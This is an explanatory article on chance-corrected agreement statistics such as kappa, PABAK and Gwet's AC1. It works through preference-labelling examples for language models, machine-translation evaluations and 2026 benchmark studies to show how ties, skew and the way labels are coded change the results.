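### One table, several results

Suppose two labellers judge 100 preference pairs with a tie option:

| | Labeller 2: A better | Labeller 2: tie | Labeller 2: B better | Total |
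|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller 1: A better | 35 | 8 | 4 | 47 |
| Labeller 1: tie | 7 | 10 | 6 | 23 |
| Labeller 1: B better | 4 | 7 | 19 | 30 |
| Total | 46 | 25 | 29 | 100 |

They agree on 35 + 10 + 19 = 64 pairs. Of the 36 disagreements, 28 involve a tie and 8 are reversals. Four treatments of these labels give very different results:

| Treatment | Observed disagreement | Expected by chance | Coefficient |
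|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary kappa | 0.36 | 0.639 | 0.44 |
| Linear weighted kappa | 0.22 | 0.457 | 0.52 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.15 | 0.366 | 0.59 |
| Ordinary kappa, ties removed | 0.129 | 0.467 | 0.72 |

Chance agreement is 0.47 × 0.46 + 0.23 × 0.25 + 0.30 × 0.29 = 0.361, so ordinary kappa is (0.64 − 0.361)/(1 − 0.361), or 0.44. Fleiss' kappa and alpha for unordered labels are also 0.44, because the two labellers used each label at similar rates.

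**Weighted kappa.** Partial credit reduces both observed and expected disagreement, so it does not automatically raise kappa. Kappa rises here because reversals are especially rare. The labellers reversed each other on 8 pairs, compared with 27 expected by chance, and disagreed over a tie on 28, compared with about 37 expected. Giving tie disputes less weight makes the coefficient depend more on the reversals. If reversals had made up a larger share of the disagreements than expected by chance, the same weights would have lowered kappa. Alpha with squared distances gives 0.59, the same as quadratic weighted kappa.

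Dropping the 38 pairs that either labeller called a tie removes 28 of the 36 disagreements. The labellers agree on 54 of the remaining 62 pairs, or 87%. Chance agreement also rises, from 0.36 to 0.53, because only two labels are left. This limits the gain in kappa, which rises to 0.72.

The last figure measures whether the labellers prefer the same response when both see a difference, but not whether they agree that there is a difference. To check that, a developer can merge the two preferences into a single label, "not a tie". The labellers then agree on 72 pairs out of 100, compared with 63.5 expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.23. They usually agree on which response is better, but agree little better than chance on when to call a tie. The three-way kappa of 0.44 doesn't show this pattern, which would give a developer reason to check what the rubric says about ties.

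Removing ties can also make production data look better than it is. In production, most pairs may go to only one labeller each, so the developer can remove only the ties that this labeller called. Labeller 1 expressed a preference on 77 pairs. Labeller 2 agreed with 54 of those preferences (70%), called a tie on 15 and preferred the other response on 8. If labeller 1 had worked alone, all 77 preferences would have gone into training. The 87% agreement covers only the 62 pairs on which both labellers expressed a preference, and the developer can identify such pairs only when two people judge each one.

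If the interface had offered no tie option and both labellers had settled their ties by tossing a coin, they would have matched on about half of the 38 pairs that involve a tie. Together with the other 54 matches, that makes 73% raw agreement and a kappa of about 0.44. Most people probably lean slightly one way even when they would rather call a tie, so actual agreement might be a little higher.

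### Chance agreement when ties are common

With randomised positions, A and B should win about equally often. Let t be the share of labels that are ties. Each response then wins with a share of (1 − t)/2, and adding the squares of the three shares gives

p_e = t² + (1 − t)²/2

| Tie share, t | Chance agreement, p_e | Corrected value of 64% raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 0.3 | 0.335 | 0.46 |
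| 0.8 | 0.66 | −0.06 |

Chance agreement first falls as ties become more common, because labellers are spreading their choices over three labels. It is lowest, at one third, when a third of labels are ties. It then rises, and passes the 50% expected from a coin toss once more than two thirds of labels are ties. At 80% ties, two people who agree on 64% of pairs are doing slightly worse than chance.

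The formula assumes that labellers choose A and B equally often. In the worked table, where 24% of labels are ties, it gives a chance agreement of 0.346. The chance agreement used in ordinary kappa was 0.361, because both labellers chose A more often than B.

### A precedent from machine translation

Machine translation researchers faced the same problem years before preference data became important for language models. The Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT) ran a yearly contest in which people ranked five translations of a sentence from best to worst, with ties allowed. Each full ranking gave ten pairwise comparisons. Two people agreed on a comparison if both preferred the same translation or both ranked the two equally.

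The organisers of the 2010 contest assumed that these three outcomes were equally likely by chance, so p_e was 1/3. Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues (2011) pointed out in *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation* that the "kappa" in the official report was therefore really S. They also showed that the assumption fails even for someone who clicks at random. Each translation receives one of five ranks, so two random ranks tie one time in five and p_e is 0.2² + 0.8²/2, or 0.36.

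Bojar and colleagues preferred to estimate chance agreement from how often labellers actually called ties. In the 2010 data, 16.8% of comparisons were ties, so the formula above gives a chance agreement of 0.374. Using this figure lowered the chance-corrected agreement between labellers from 0.487 to 0.454. They call the difference rather small, but think it matters more when a developer is comparing tasks or checking individual labellers. Suppose two labellers each repeat their own earlier labels 75% of the time. The corrected figure is 0.62 for one who calls ties on 30% of pairs, but only 0.26 for one who calls ties on 80%.

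The organisers also included a human translation among the machine ones to check that labellers were paying attention. Labellers nearly always ranked it at least as high as the machine translations, so they agreed easily on comparisons that involved it. Excluding those comparisons lowered agreement from 0.454 to 0.403.

By 2013 the official report had adopted the correction. Bojar, Buck and colleagues (2013), in *Findings of the 2013 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation*, give chance agreement as

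P(E) = P(A>B)² + P(A=B)² + P(A<B)²

and estimate the three probabilities from how often labellers actually called ties. They name the result Cohen's kappa, but the shared probabilities make it Scott's pi. Across ten language pairs, their values ranged from 0.168 to 0.299. Among the researchers who took part the range was 0.315 to 0.457, and among paid crowdworkers it was 0.075 to 0.324.

Ties also affected which system won. The 2010 contest scored a system by how often it did at least as well as a rival, so a tie counted as a win. On English-to-Czech translation, CU-Bojar beat PC-Trans by 65.6% to 62.1% on that measure. When only outright wins counted, PC-Trans led by 49.4% to 45.0%. With ties left out, each won about 57% of its remaining comparisons. The 2011 analysis recommended leaving ties out, and the 2013 contest did so when it scored systems. Its kappas still included ties and so probably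 understate how well labellers agreed on the comparisons that decided the scores.

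## Why does raw agreement mislead when one answer usually wins?

Labellers who choose the same answer most of the time will usually match each other, even if they have not judged anything. Suppose two labellers compare a new model's responses with those of an older baseline model, and each picks the new model 95% of the time without reading. They agree on about 90.5% of pairs (0.95² + 0.05²), which is the rate expected by chance, so their kappa is 0.

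Labels are skewed when most of them are the same. Skew raises chance agreement, which leaves less room for labellers to agree more often than they would by chance. The table below assumes both labellers use the more common label equally often.

| Share of the commoner label | Chance agreement | Raw agreement needed for a kappa of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 80% | 68% | 87.2% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 96.2% |
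| 99% | 98.0% | 99.2% |

Artstein and Poesio point out that if two labellers each choose the more common of two answers for 95% of items, agreeing on 90% of items is slightly worse than chance, which would produce 90.5% agreement.

### Agreement on the exceptions

Now suppose that two labellers read every response in 100 comparisons and give these verdicts:

| | B prefers new model | B prefers baseline | Total for A |
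|---|---|---|---|
| A prefers new model | 88 | 5 | 93 |
| A prefers baseline | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Total for B | 93 | 7 | 100 |

Their raw agreement, p_o, is 0.90. Each labeller prefers the new model in 93% of pairs, so chance agreement, p_e, is 0.93² + 0.07², or about 0.87. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.87)/(1 − 0.87), or about 0.23.

Both labellers chose the new model in 88 pairs, but chance alone predicts 86.5 such agreements, so correcting for chance removes most of them. Both chose the baseline in two pairs, where chance predicts 0.5. Altogether, they agree on about three more pairs than chance predicts, out of a possible 13.

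Artstein and Poesio show that when two labellers use a rare label equally often, kappa is close to the share of one labeller's rare labels that the other also chose. Here A prefers the baseline in seven pairs and B agrees on two of them, a share of 0.29. Subtracting a small correction, 5/93, gives a kappa of 0.23.

A few pairs can therefore change kappa a lot. If the labellers had both chosen the baseline in four pairs and the new model in 86, raw agreement would still be 90%, but kappa would be 0.39. If they had never both chosen the baseline and had both chosen the new model in 90 pairs, kappa would be −0.05. *ragR* (2026), a software paper on testing AI systems that retrieve documents, explains that when nearly all items receive one label, kappa depends almost entirely on the few items in the rarer category.

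Kappa can stay high on skewed data if labellers agree on the exceptions. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) built pairs of responses to test model judges and had two people check them. In each pair of one 100-pair set, one response gave a complete chain of reasoning and the other left out or weakened a step. Both people preferred the complete response in 91 pairs, and they also agreed on the other nine, which gives a kappa of 1.

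In another set of 200 pairs, the two responses reached the same final answer. The labellers agreed on 92% of these pairs, and both called 183 equivalent. If they were choosing only between "equivalent" and "not equivalent", they both marked one pair as not equivalent and split on the other 16. Kappa would then be between 0.07 and 0.10, depending on how many of the 16 each labeller called equivalent. Zhao and colleagues leave kappa out because of the skew and report alternatives such as Gwet's AC1.

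### The same judgements as left or right

Suppose the developer of the new model had hidden the models' names, randomised which response appeared on the left and shown both labellers the same order. The developer could then record the 100 judgements above as "left" or "right". The new model appears on the left in about half the pairs, so the expected counts are:

| | B chose left | B chose right | Total for A |
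|---|---|---|---|
| A chose left | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| A chose right | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total for B | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Raw agreement is still 0.90, because two people who choose the same response also choose the same model and the same side. But p_e is now 0.5, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.80. An uneven draw makes little difference. If the new model appeared on the left in 60 pairs, kappa would be about 0.79.

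Kappa is 0.23 with model labels and 0.80 with position labels, although nobody changed a verdict. With model labels, chance agreement already accounts for the new model usually winning, so the 0.23 measures whether the labellers identify the same exceptions. Position labels don't reflect that trend, so the 0.80 measures whether the labellers pick the same response when they can't see which model wrote it.

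Each coding can miss one kind of careless labelling. Suppose the new model always uses bullet points, and two labellers independently choose the bulleted response 95% of the time without reading anything else. Or suppose they independently choose the left-hand response 95% of the time without reading either response.

| Labellers' habit | Raw agreement | Kappa with model labels | Kappa with position labels |
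|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the response with bullet points | 90.5% | 0 | 0.81 |
| Choose the response on the left | 90.5% | 0.81 | 0 |

A developer who calculates both values can catch either habit. Hiding the models' names does not prevent the first, because a recognisable style can identify a model just as well.

Position labels work only if both labellers see the same order. If each sees a separately shuffled order, "left" can mean different responses, so the developer needs to convert the choices back to responses before comparing them. In *Crafter* (2026), a study of AI-generated scientific figures, annotators compared a model's figure with a human-drawn one in a hidden, random order. The researchers converted each verdict to "model", "tie" or "human". Their automatic judge agreed with the majority of annotators in 72% of cases, with a kappa of 0.58.

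Readers can calculate chance agreement, p_e, from raw agreement, p_o, and κ, using p_e = (p_o − κ)/(1 − κ). For *Crafter* it is about one third, which is the lowest possible value with three labels when both sides use each label at the same rate as each other. Skew therefore did little to raise the raw agreement of 72%.

Labelling verdicts by model name can also make the estimate of chance agreement too low when a project compares many models. Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026), in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, had people compare responses from six models and coded each verdict as the preferred model or a tie. Krippendorff's alpha for five people was 0.47. Each pair offered only two models, but calculating chance agreement from the pooled labels treats all six as available every time. About 23% of verdicts were ties. If the six models won about equally often, chance agreement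 would be about 15% with this coding and 35% with the labels "first response", "tie" and "second response". With the second coding, the same raw agreement would give an alpha of about 0.3.

### Which value matters for which use

For training a reward model, the value computed from position labels is the better starting point. A reward model scores a text without information about who wrote it, so the developer needs to know whether another labeller would have picked the same text. In the example, a second labeller would reverse one label in ten.

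The exceptions matter too when one model supplies nearly all the winners. A reward model that learned only to recognise the new model's style would match 93% of A's labels. According to *DynaCF* (2026), a paper on this kind of shortcut, reward models often favour surface features such as length and formatting over quality. Only the seven pairs in which A preferred the baseline provide evidence against this shortcut, and B confirmed two of them. A high kappa calculated from position labels would not show how weak that evidence is. Including more models, so that no single style usually wins, should help more than collecting extra labels on the same two.

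When a developer compares two models, kappa with model labels shows whether the verdicts contain any reliable information beyond the overall trend. Whether the developer needs that information depends on the purpose of the comparison. *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model for businesses, describes a typical method in which people compare each model with a fixed competitor, in shuffled order, and the win rate counts each tie as half a win. Labellers A and B would both report a win rate of 93% for the new model, although they disagree about which seven pairs it lost. That disagreement hardly matters for choosing the better model overall.

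It matters a lot if the developer wants to study the losses. An engineer looking for the new model's weaknesses might collect the seven prompts on which A preferred the baseline, but B disagrees with A on most of them. Some of the losses may be labelling mistakes. If the new model were better in every pair and each labeller slipped at random 7% of the time, they would still agree on 87% of pairs, but kappa would be 0 and the reported win rate would be too low.

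### Where skew comes from

Four common features of comparison data make one label dominate. A batch of easy pairs can also raise agreement even when the labels are evenly split, so label shares alone aren't enough to detect this effect.

| Source | Label that dominates | Effect of randomising the order |
|---|---|---|
| One model usually wins | That model | Evens out position labels, but not model labels |
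| The better response has a fixed position | That position | Removes the skew |
| Ties are frequent | Tie | None |
| Few responses meet, or fail, a rubric criterion | The usual answer, yes or no | None, because there is no pair to reorder |
| Most pairs are easy | Often none | Evens out positions, but the pairs stay easy |

The share of each label also can't show whether skew comes from the items or from the people labelling them. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) had three evaluators classify 57 medical trials. One question was whether a trial had randomised individuals or whole communities. One evaluator never chose "community", and the other two chose it four and six times. All three agreed on 84.2% of the trials, but kappa was 0.042. The counts imply that the two who used "community" agreed on it for only one trial.

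Zec and colleagues think it reasonable that most trials really did randomise individuals. But they say that when evaluators classified each trial's design, they chose "parallel" too often because they lacked the expertise to recognise less common designs. Similarly, in preference data, a new model may win 93% of pairs because it is better or because labellers can't spot its errors.

#### A fixed display position

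RewardBench is a set of nearly 3,000 response pairs for testing reward models and model judges, with the better response in each pair already known. The standard loader for model judges always puts the better response in position A. *Reliability without Validity* reports that kappa was 0.000 for every judge under this arrangement.

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a judge chooses A in 92% of pairs. The correct answer is always A, so p_o is 0.92. The answer key's share of A is 1 and its share of B is 0, so

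p_e = 1 × 0.92 + 0 × 0.08 = 0.92

and kappa is (0.92 − 0.92)/(1 − 0.92) = 0. A judge that chose A in 60% of pairs would also get 0, with both p_o and p_e at 0.60. Whenever one side uses a single label throughout, p_e equals p_o. The paper describes p_e as collapsing, but it actually rises until it equals raw agreement.

These zeros reveal a fault in the test, since a judge that always chose A without reading would score 100%. They don't measure the judges' skill. After the researchers randomised the order separately for each pair, kappa for the 21 judges ranged from 0.616 to 0.898.

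Human labellers can produce the same result. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media posts about AI harms, kappa fell to 0.000 on subsets where one of the two annotators gave the dominant label every time. An annotator may do this out of carelessness or because a small sample contains no exceptions.

#### Frequent ties

A tie favours neither side, so randomising the order of the responses can't make ties less common. Chance agreement exceeds 50% when more than two thirds of labels are ties, as the earlier formula shows.

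Comparisons of similar models produce more ties. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) analyses votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models. The median tie rate was 21.1% among pairs of models with nearly equal records, and ties became rarer as the gap between models grew. A rate of 21% is too low to cause much skew by itself, but two versions of the same model, or responses that reach the same answer, can produce far more ties, as in the 200 pairs checked for Zhao and colleagues.

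A batch with many ties can also show high raw agreement while containing few agreed preferences. If two labellers both call a tie in 85 of 100 pairs and agree on a winner in five more, their raw agreement is 90%, but a reward model has only five agreed preferences to learn from.

#### Rare answers on a rubric criterion

Some projects ask labellers or model judges to check each response against a list of criteria as well as, or instead of, choosing between two responses. If nearly every response meets a criterion, or almost none does, labellers will agree mostly on the more common answer.

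Artstein gives an extreme example from a biology text in which about 200 of more than 19,000 words and symbols belonged to passages about renaming genes. If two people each marked 200 words and symbols with no overlap, they would still agree on 98% of the text, but their kappa would be about −0.01. *Exposía* (2026), a study of how people assess academic writing, describes the same pattern for rarely used criteria, where a few deductions on different items can bring alpha below 0 despite high raw agreement.

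Adding irrelevant criteria inflates raw agreement further. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) uses a task in which people mark which animals are present. Adding irrelevant animals to the list raises overall agreement because every shared "no" counts as a match, but the labels that matter are no more reliable. The paper recommends reporting agreement separately for each label.

High raw agreement on skewed criteria can still be genuine. In *ARE-bench* (2026), a test of AI research agents, two model judges gave these verdicts on 9,874 checklist items:

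| | Qwen: pass | Qwen: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek: pass | 8,043 | 67 | 8,110 |
| DeepSeek: fail | 648 | 1,116 | 1,764 |
| Total | 8,691 | 1,183 | 9,874 |

The judges agreed on 92.8% of items, only slightly more than the labellers in the example of 100 comparisons, but the judges' kappa was 0.72 and the labellers' was 0.23. The judges' verdicts were less skewed, and they agreed much more often on the rarer verdict. By chance, both would be expected to fail about 211 items, but they both failed 1,116. The table also shows that DeepSeek was stricter, failing 648 items that Qwen passed, while Qwen failed only 67 that DeepSeek passed.

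#### Easy pairs

Suppose one response is obviously broken in 80 out of 100 pairs. Both labellers always reject it, and they each toss a coin to decide the other 20 pairs, so they agree on about 90 pairs. If the broken response appears on each side equally often, p_e is 0.5 and kappa is 0.80, as in the left-or-right example above. If only 20 pairs were obvious, the same labellers would agree on about 60 and their kappa would be 0.20.

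Randomising the order removes position as a clue and brings p_e to 0.5, but it doesn't change p_o, because both labellers will spot a broken response on either side. Labelling the responses by model doesn't solve the problem either if each model produces half of the broken responses. In this simple case, kappa equals the share of easy pairs, so it depends on the batch at least as much as on the labellers.

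Real comparisons show a similar effect. *BlenderWorld* (2026), a test of AI agents that build 3D scenes, compares model judges with the majority verdict of three human reviewers.

| Judge | Agreement on all 147 pairs | Agreement on pairs less than 10 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-terra | 83% | 69% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 78% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 77% | 56% |

These percentages are consistent with 70 close pairs, which would mean every judge agreed with people on about 95% of the other 77. If close pairs had made up only a fifth of the batch, GPT-5.6-terra's overall agreement would have been about 91%, even though the judge was no better.

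*ReFigBench* (2026), which tests how well AI systems rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, has a larger sample. Its automatic judge matched 72.4% of 2,990 human preferences. The judge matched 46.7%, about chance level, when its scores for the two figures differed by less than two points, and 58.2% when they differed by two to five points. This implies roughly 80% for larger differences. The scores come from the judge itself, so the differences partly reflect its own uncertainty rather than how hard people found the pairs.

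In the same study, pairs of people agreed on only 59.1% of the 154 comparisons that both had labelled. The judge seems to have done better than the people, but the two results can be compared fairly only if those 154 comparisons were about as hard as the rest.

A developer can reduce this problem by sorting pairs by expected difficulty before labelling and reporting agreement for each group. Sorting them afterwards by whether labellers agreed would be circular. If the developer knows the source of the easy pairs, they can also recalculate agreement without them, as Bojar and colleagues did when they excluded comparisons with a human translation.

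## When does kappa itself mislead, and what can replace it?

Kappa misleads when readers treat it as a measure of labelling quality alone. Its value also depends on how often each label occurs, so careful labellers can get a low kappa on a batch where one label is rare. Several alternatives stay high on such data. In the earlier example of 100 comparisons, where two labellers agreed on 90 and kappa was 0.23, prevalence-adjusted kappa is 0.80 and Gwet's AC1 is 0.89. Neither alternative shows that the labellers agreed on only two of the baseline model's wins, but measuring agreement separately on the rarer label does.

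### The two paradoxes

Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described two paradoxes of kappa in 1990. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) illustrates both with tables of 100 items modelled on the original papers.

The first paradox is that high agreement can come with a low kappa:

| Both chose 1 | A chose 1, B chose 2 | A chose 2, B chose 1 | Both chose 2 | Raw agreement | Kappa |
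|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 9 | 6 | 45 | 85% | 0.70 |
| 80 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 85% | 0.32 |

The labellers disagree on 15 items in both rows, but skew raises chance agreement from 0.50 to 0.78 in the second.

The second paradox extends an effect described earlier. Kappa can be higher when the labellers lean in opposite directions than when they lean the same way:

| Both chose 1 | A chose 1, B chose 2 | A chose 2, B chose 1 | Both chose 2 | Raw agreement | Kappa |
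|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 15 | 25 | 15 | 60% | 0.13 |
| 25 | 35 | 5 | 35 | 60% | 0.26 |

In the first row, both labellers favour label 1, which A chooses for 60% of items and B for 70%. Kappa is twice as high in the second row, where A still chooses label 1 for 60% of items but B chooses it for only 30%.

Byrt, Bishop and Carlin separated the causes in 1993 with two indexes. The prevalence index, PI, is the share of items that both people gave label 1 minus the share that both gave label 2. The bias index, BI, is the difference between the labellers' shares of label 1. Xie, in *Agree or Disagree?*, gives the formula that connects them to kappa when there are two labels:

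κ = (2p_o − 1 − PI² + BI²)/(1 − PI² + BI²)

When raw agreement is fixed below 100%, a larger PI lowers kappa (the first paradox) and a larger BI raises it. The second pair of tables shows both effects: the absolute value of PI falls from 0.30 to 0.10, and that of BI grows from 0.10 to 0.30. Each change accounts for about half of the rise in kappa.

### The remedies on one table

In the 100 comparisons, both labellers preferred the new model in 88 pairs and the baseline in 2, and they split 5 and 5 on the rest. The proposed remedies give these results:

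| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | (0.90 − 0.87)/(1 − 0.87) | 0.23 |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 2 × 0.90 − 1 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | (0.90 − 0.13)/(1 − 0.13) | 0.89 |
| Agreement on the new model | 2 × 88/(93 + 93) | 0.95 |
| Agreement on the baseline | 2 × 2/(7 + 7) | 0.29 |

**Prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK)**, introduced by Byrt and his colleagues, is kappa computed after replacing the two agreement counts with their average and doing the same for the two disagreement counts. Here that turns 88, 5, 5 and 2 into 45, 5, 5 and 45, the same table that the labels "left" and "right" produced earlier. With two labels, PABAK always equals 2p_o − 1, so it is the older coefficient S under another name. It removes the effect of skew by ignoring the label shares, and it carries no information beyond raw agreement. If the labellers had agreed on 90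 wins for the new model and none for the baseline, PABAK would still be 0.80.

**AC1**, devised by the statistician Kilem Gwet, keeps the usual formula but changes p_e to 2p(1 − p), where p is the average of the two labellers' shares of one label. Here p is 0.93, so p_e is 0.13. For more than two labels, p_e is the sum of p(1 − p) over all labels, divided by the number of labels minus one. Adding a label that nobody uses therefore lowers p_e and raises AC1, a flaw AC1 shares with S. If the developer had offered an unused tie option, AC1 would have risen from 0.885 to 0.893. With evenly split labels and the same 90% agreement, it would have risen from 0.80 to 0.87.

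**Agreement on each label.** Cicchetti and Feinstein responded to the paradoxes by reporting two numbers instead of one, one for each label. Each number is twice the count of items on which both labellers used the label, divided by the total number of times the two labellers used it. The 0.29 means that when one labeller preferred the baseline, the other did so 29% of the time.

The earlier link between kappa and the rare label is exact when both labellers use each of the two labels equally often. Kappa then equals the chance-corrected agreement on either label. Here chance agreement is 0.07 for the baseline and 0.93 for the new model, and correcting either label's unrounded agreement figure gives 0.23.

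The prevalence index also shows how the coefficients differ. Xie rewrites AC1 as

AC1 = (2p_o − 1 + PI²)/(1 + PI²)

When both labellers have the same share of each verdict, the formula for kappa is the same as AC1's but with minus signs before PI². Skew therefore lowers kappa, raises AC1 and leaves PABAK unchanged. When verdicts are recorded by position, PI is close to zero and all three measures give 0.80. The choice of measure matters mainly when verdicts are recorded by model, when ties are frequent, or when the labels are for yes-or-no rubric criteria.

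### Where AC1's chance term comes from

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, assumes that people guess on only some items. A labeller either knows the right label and gives it, or doesn't know and picks one at random. Two labellers agree by chance when they give the same label to an item and at least one of them guessed.

1. If at least one labeller tosses a coin, the two agree half the time.
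2. Nobody can observe how often that happens, so Gwet estimates it from the label shares. Pure coin-tossing would split the labels evenly. When nearly all items truly belong to one label, a split closer to even suggests more guessing.
3. He takes 4p(1 − p) as the estimate. It is 1 when the labels are evenly split and 0 when they are all the same.
4. Half of that is 2p(1 − p), the chance term in AC1.

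For the 100 comparisons, AC1 treats 26% of pairs as involving a guess (4 × 0.93 × 0.07 ≈ 0.26) and half of those as chance agreements.

In Gwet's example, two raters sorted 125 people into "+" and "−". Both chose "+" for 118 people. They disagreed on the other seven, with one rater choosing "−" for five of them and the other rater choosing it for two, so they never both chose "−". Raw agreement is 94%, but Scott's pi is −0.03. Gwet considers this the opposite of what intuition suggests, and his formula gives 0.94. A critic could reply that each of the seven times a rater chose "−", the other rater disagreed.

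The third step is the weakest for preference data. If the developer randomises the order of responses, careful labellers should choose left and right equally often. The formula would then wrongly treat every pair as involving a guess, although the resulting chance level of 0.5 is reasonable.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, object to AC1's formula. Its term for chance agreement, 2p(1 − p), is how often two people would disagree if they labelled independently and each used a label at rate p. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, which they find counterintuitive. AC1 can also be high when the two sets of verdicts are unrelated. The labellers described earlier, who each picked the new model 95% of the time without reading, have a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.90.

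Vach and Gerke give a more extreme example, in which two raters each give the common label to 90% of items and agree as rarely as those shares allow. Both choose the common label for 80 of 100 items, but they disagree on the other 20 and never agree on the rare label. Kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76.

Gwet's model treats guessing as tossing a fair coin, so it would not count a labeller who favours the new model's bullet points without reading as guessing. AC1 is therefore safest when the developer already has reason to believe that the skew comes from the responses and not from a habit the labellers share. The developer can't establish this from agreement figures alone.

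### Does kappa penalise skewed data unfairly?

Critics of kappa argue that people should not look less reliable just because one answer is usually right. Gwet's analysis gives this argument a precise form. Suppose two labellers each identify the better response 95% of the time, whichever model wrote it, and make their mistakes independently. They agree on 90.5% of pairs however often the new model is better, but the other measures change:

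| New model truly better | Kappa | AC1 | Agreement on the baseline | Baseline verdicts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of pairs | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 95% |
| 90% | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 68% |
| 95% | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 99% | 0.14 | 0.89 | 0.19 | 16% |

The labellers are equally good in every row, yet kappa falls from 0.81 to 0.14. Anyone using kappa to choose between two labelling teams could reject the better one because its batch was more skewed.

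The last column supports using kappa. When the new model is better in 99% of pairs, most verdicts for the baseline are mistakes on pairs that the new model should have won. If an engineer collected those verdicts to study the new model's weaknesses, about five in six would be on the wrong pairs. Kappa falls because the rare verdicts are less trustworthy, even though the labellers are no worse, whereas AC1 rises slightly over the same rows.

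Defenders of kappa have made this point for years. Xie, who prefers AC1, quotes Kraemer, Periyakoil and Noda as saying that a kappa of zero means either that raters can't detect the differences among patients or that the patients hardly differ, and that this is "not a flaw in kappa". Xie finds this hardly convincing when two qualified people agree on 70–90% of cases. But skew would produce high raw agreement whether or not they could spot the exceptions.

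In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013) had pairs of clinicians diagnose personality disorders in psychiatric interviews. One pair agreed that nine of their ten patients did not have dependent personality disorder but disagreed about the tenth. Raw agreement was 90%, kappa was 0 and AC1 was 0.89. Wongpakaran and colleagues, who include Gwet, conclude that AC1 is superior because it stays close to raw agreement. But the pair never agreed that a patient had the disorder, so their results are almost no evidence of whether they could recognise it, whichever coefficient is used. If neither clinician had diagnosed it in the tenth patient, agreement would have been perfect and kappa would have been undefined.

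Feng and Zhao (2016) defend AC1 on different grounds in *Do Not Force Agreement*. People guess more on harder items, so an estimate of chance agreement should rise with difficulty. They report that AC1's chance term does rise, while the one in Krippendorff's alpha falls. Krippendorff had objected that AC1 does not correct for chance in the usual sense and that data need enough variation to judge reliability. Feng and Zhao reply that high agreement with a low alpha persists even in data that pass Krippendorff's own test for variation. Their argument is a good reason to doubt that alpha's chance term measures guessing, but it does not help a developer find out whether labellers recognise the same exceptions.

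Some of the evidence for AC1 also rests on criteria that favour it. Gwet showed that AC1 has less bias than kappa, but Vach and Gerke point out that he measured bias as distance from a "true" value defined within his own model of guessing. Shankar and Bangdiwala, who recommend another coefficient, the B-statistic, favour measures that stay near raw agreement when one label dominates. In one of their examples, two people both give the common label to 90 of 100 items and disagree on the other ten. Kappa is −0.05, while AC1 and B are both about 0.89. Shankar and Bangdiwala count this as a success for AC1 and B, but a developer interested in the rare label would not, because the two people never agree on it.

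The case for kappa is stronger than the case against it whenever the rare label matters, but critics are right that a low kappa doesn't prove the labelling is bad. Raw agreement is enough if you only want to know how often two people agree, and it doesn't require a model of guessing.

### What researchers did in 2026

Papers disagree about which coefficient suits skewed labels. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tests model judges on conversations with users who show signs of psychosis. The researchers expected mostly negative verdicts and chose kappa because they considered it robust to imbalance. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) cites the same kind of imbalance as its reason for using AC1 instead of kappa. It also reports separately how many relevant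 studies the models wrongly excluded, the most serious kind of error.

For *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) paid 46 contractors to judge documents returned by search systems. One question, "Complete", was whether a document fully resolved the query with nothing important left to add. Of the yes-or-no answers, 11.8% were yes. Kappa was 0.411, while AC1 was 0.846.

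Both values imply raw agreement of about 88%. They also imply that when one contractor said yes, another said yes to the same document about 48% of the time, compared with 12% by chance. For "no", the figure was about 93%. The contractors therefore shared some idea of completeness, but when one said yes, another was about as likely to say no as yes, which most readers would not infer from an AC1 of 0.846.

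In the same study, Schmidt and colleagues used each contractor's grades to work out which of two lists of search results that person preferred. Pairs of contractors preferred the same list 72.1% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.421. This kappa is almost the same as the one for "Complete", although raw agreement was about 16 percentage points lower. For single grades from 0 to 4, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.571. Averaging each document's grades across a panel raised reliability to 0.802, measured by an intraclass correlation, which compares differences between documents with differences between the people grading them.

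*AnyGroundBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models locate described events in videos, used a second annotator to check quality-control decisions, most of which were "acceptable". Overall agreement was 91% and AC1 was 0.879, which the paper treats as high reliability. For surgery videos, the figures were 83% and 0.782. If there were only two possible decisions and both reviewers rejected about the same share of items, the surgery figures imply a kappa between roughly 0.1 and 0.3. When one reviewer rejected an item, the other would have rejected it only a fifth to two fifths of the time. Users of the benchmark need this figure most, because the purpose of quality control is to reject bad items.

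In *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis*, Mohtadi and Demartini (2026) used AC1 as their main measure for comparing people with model judges on search results. Only 15–27% of the results were relevant, and in some groups of similar results almost all the labels were the same. One advantage they list is that AC1 takes disagreement as its baseline, the property that Vach and Gerke criticise.

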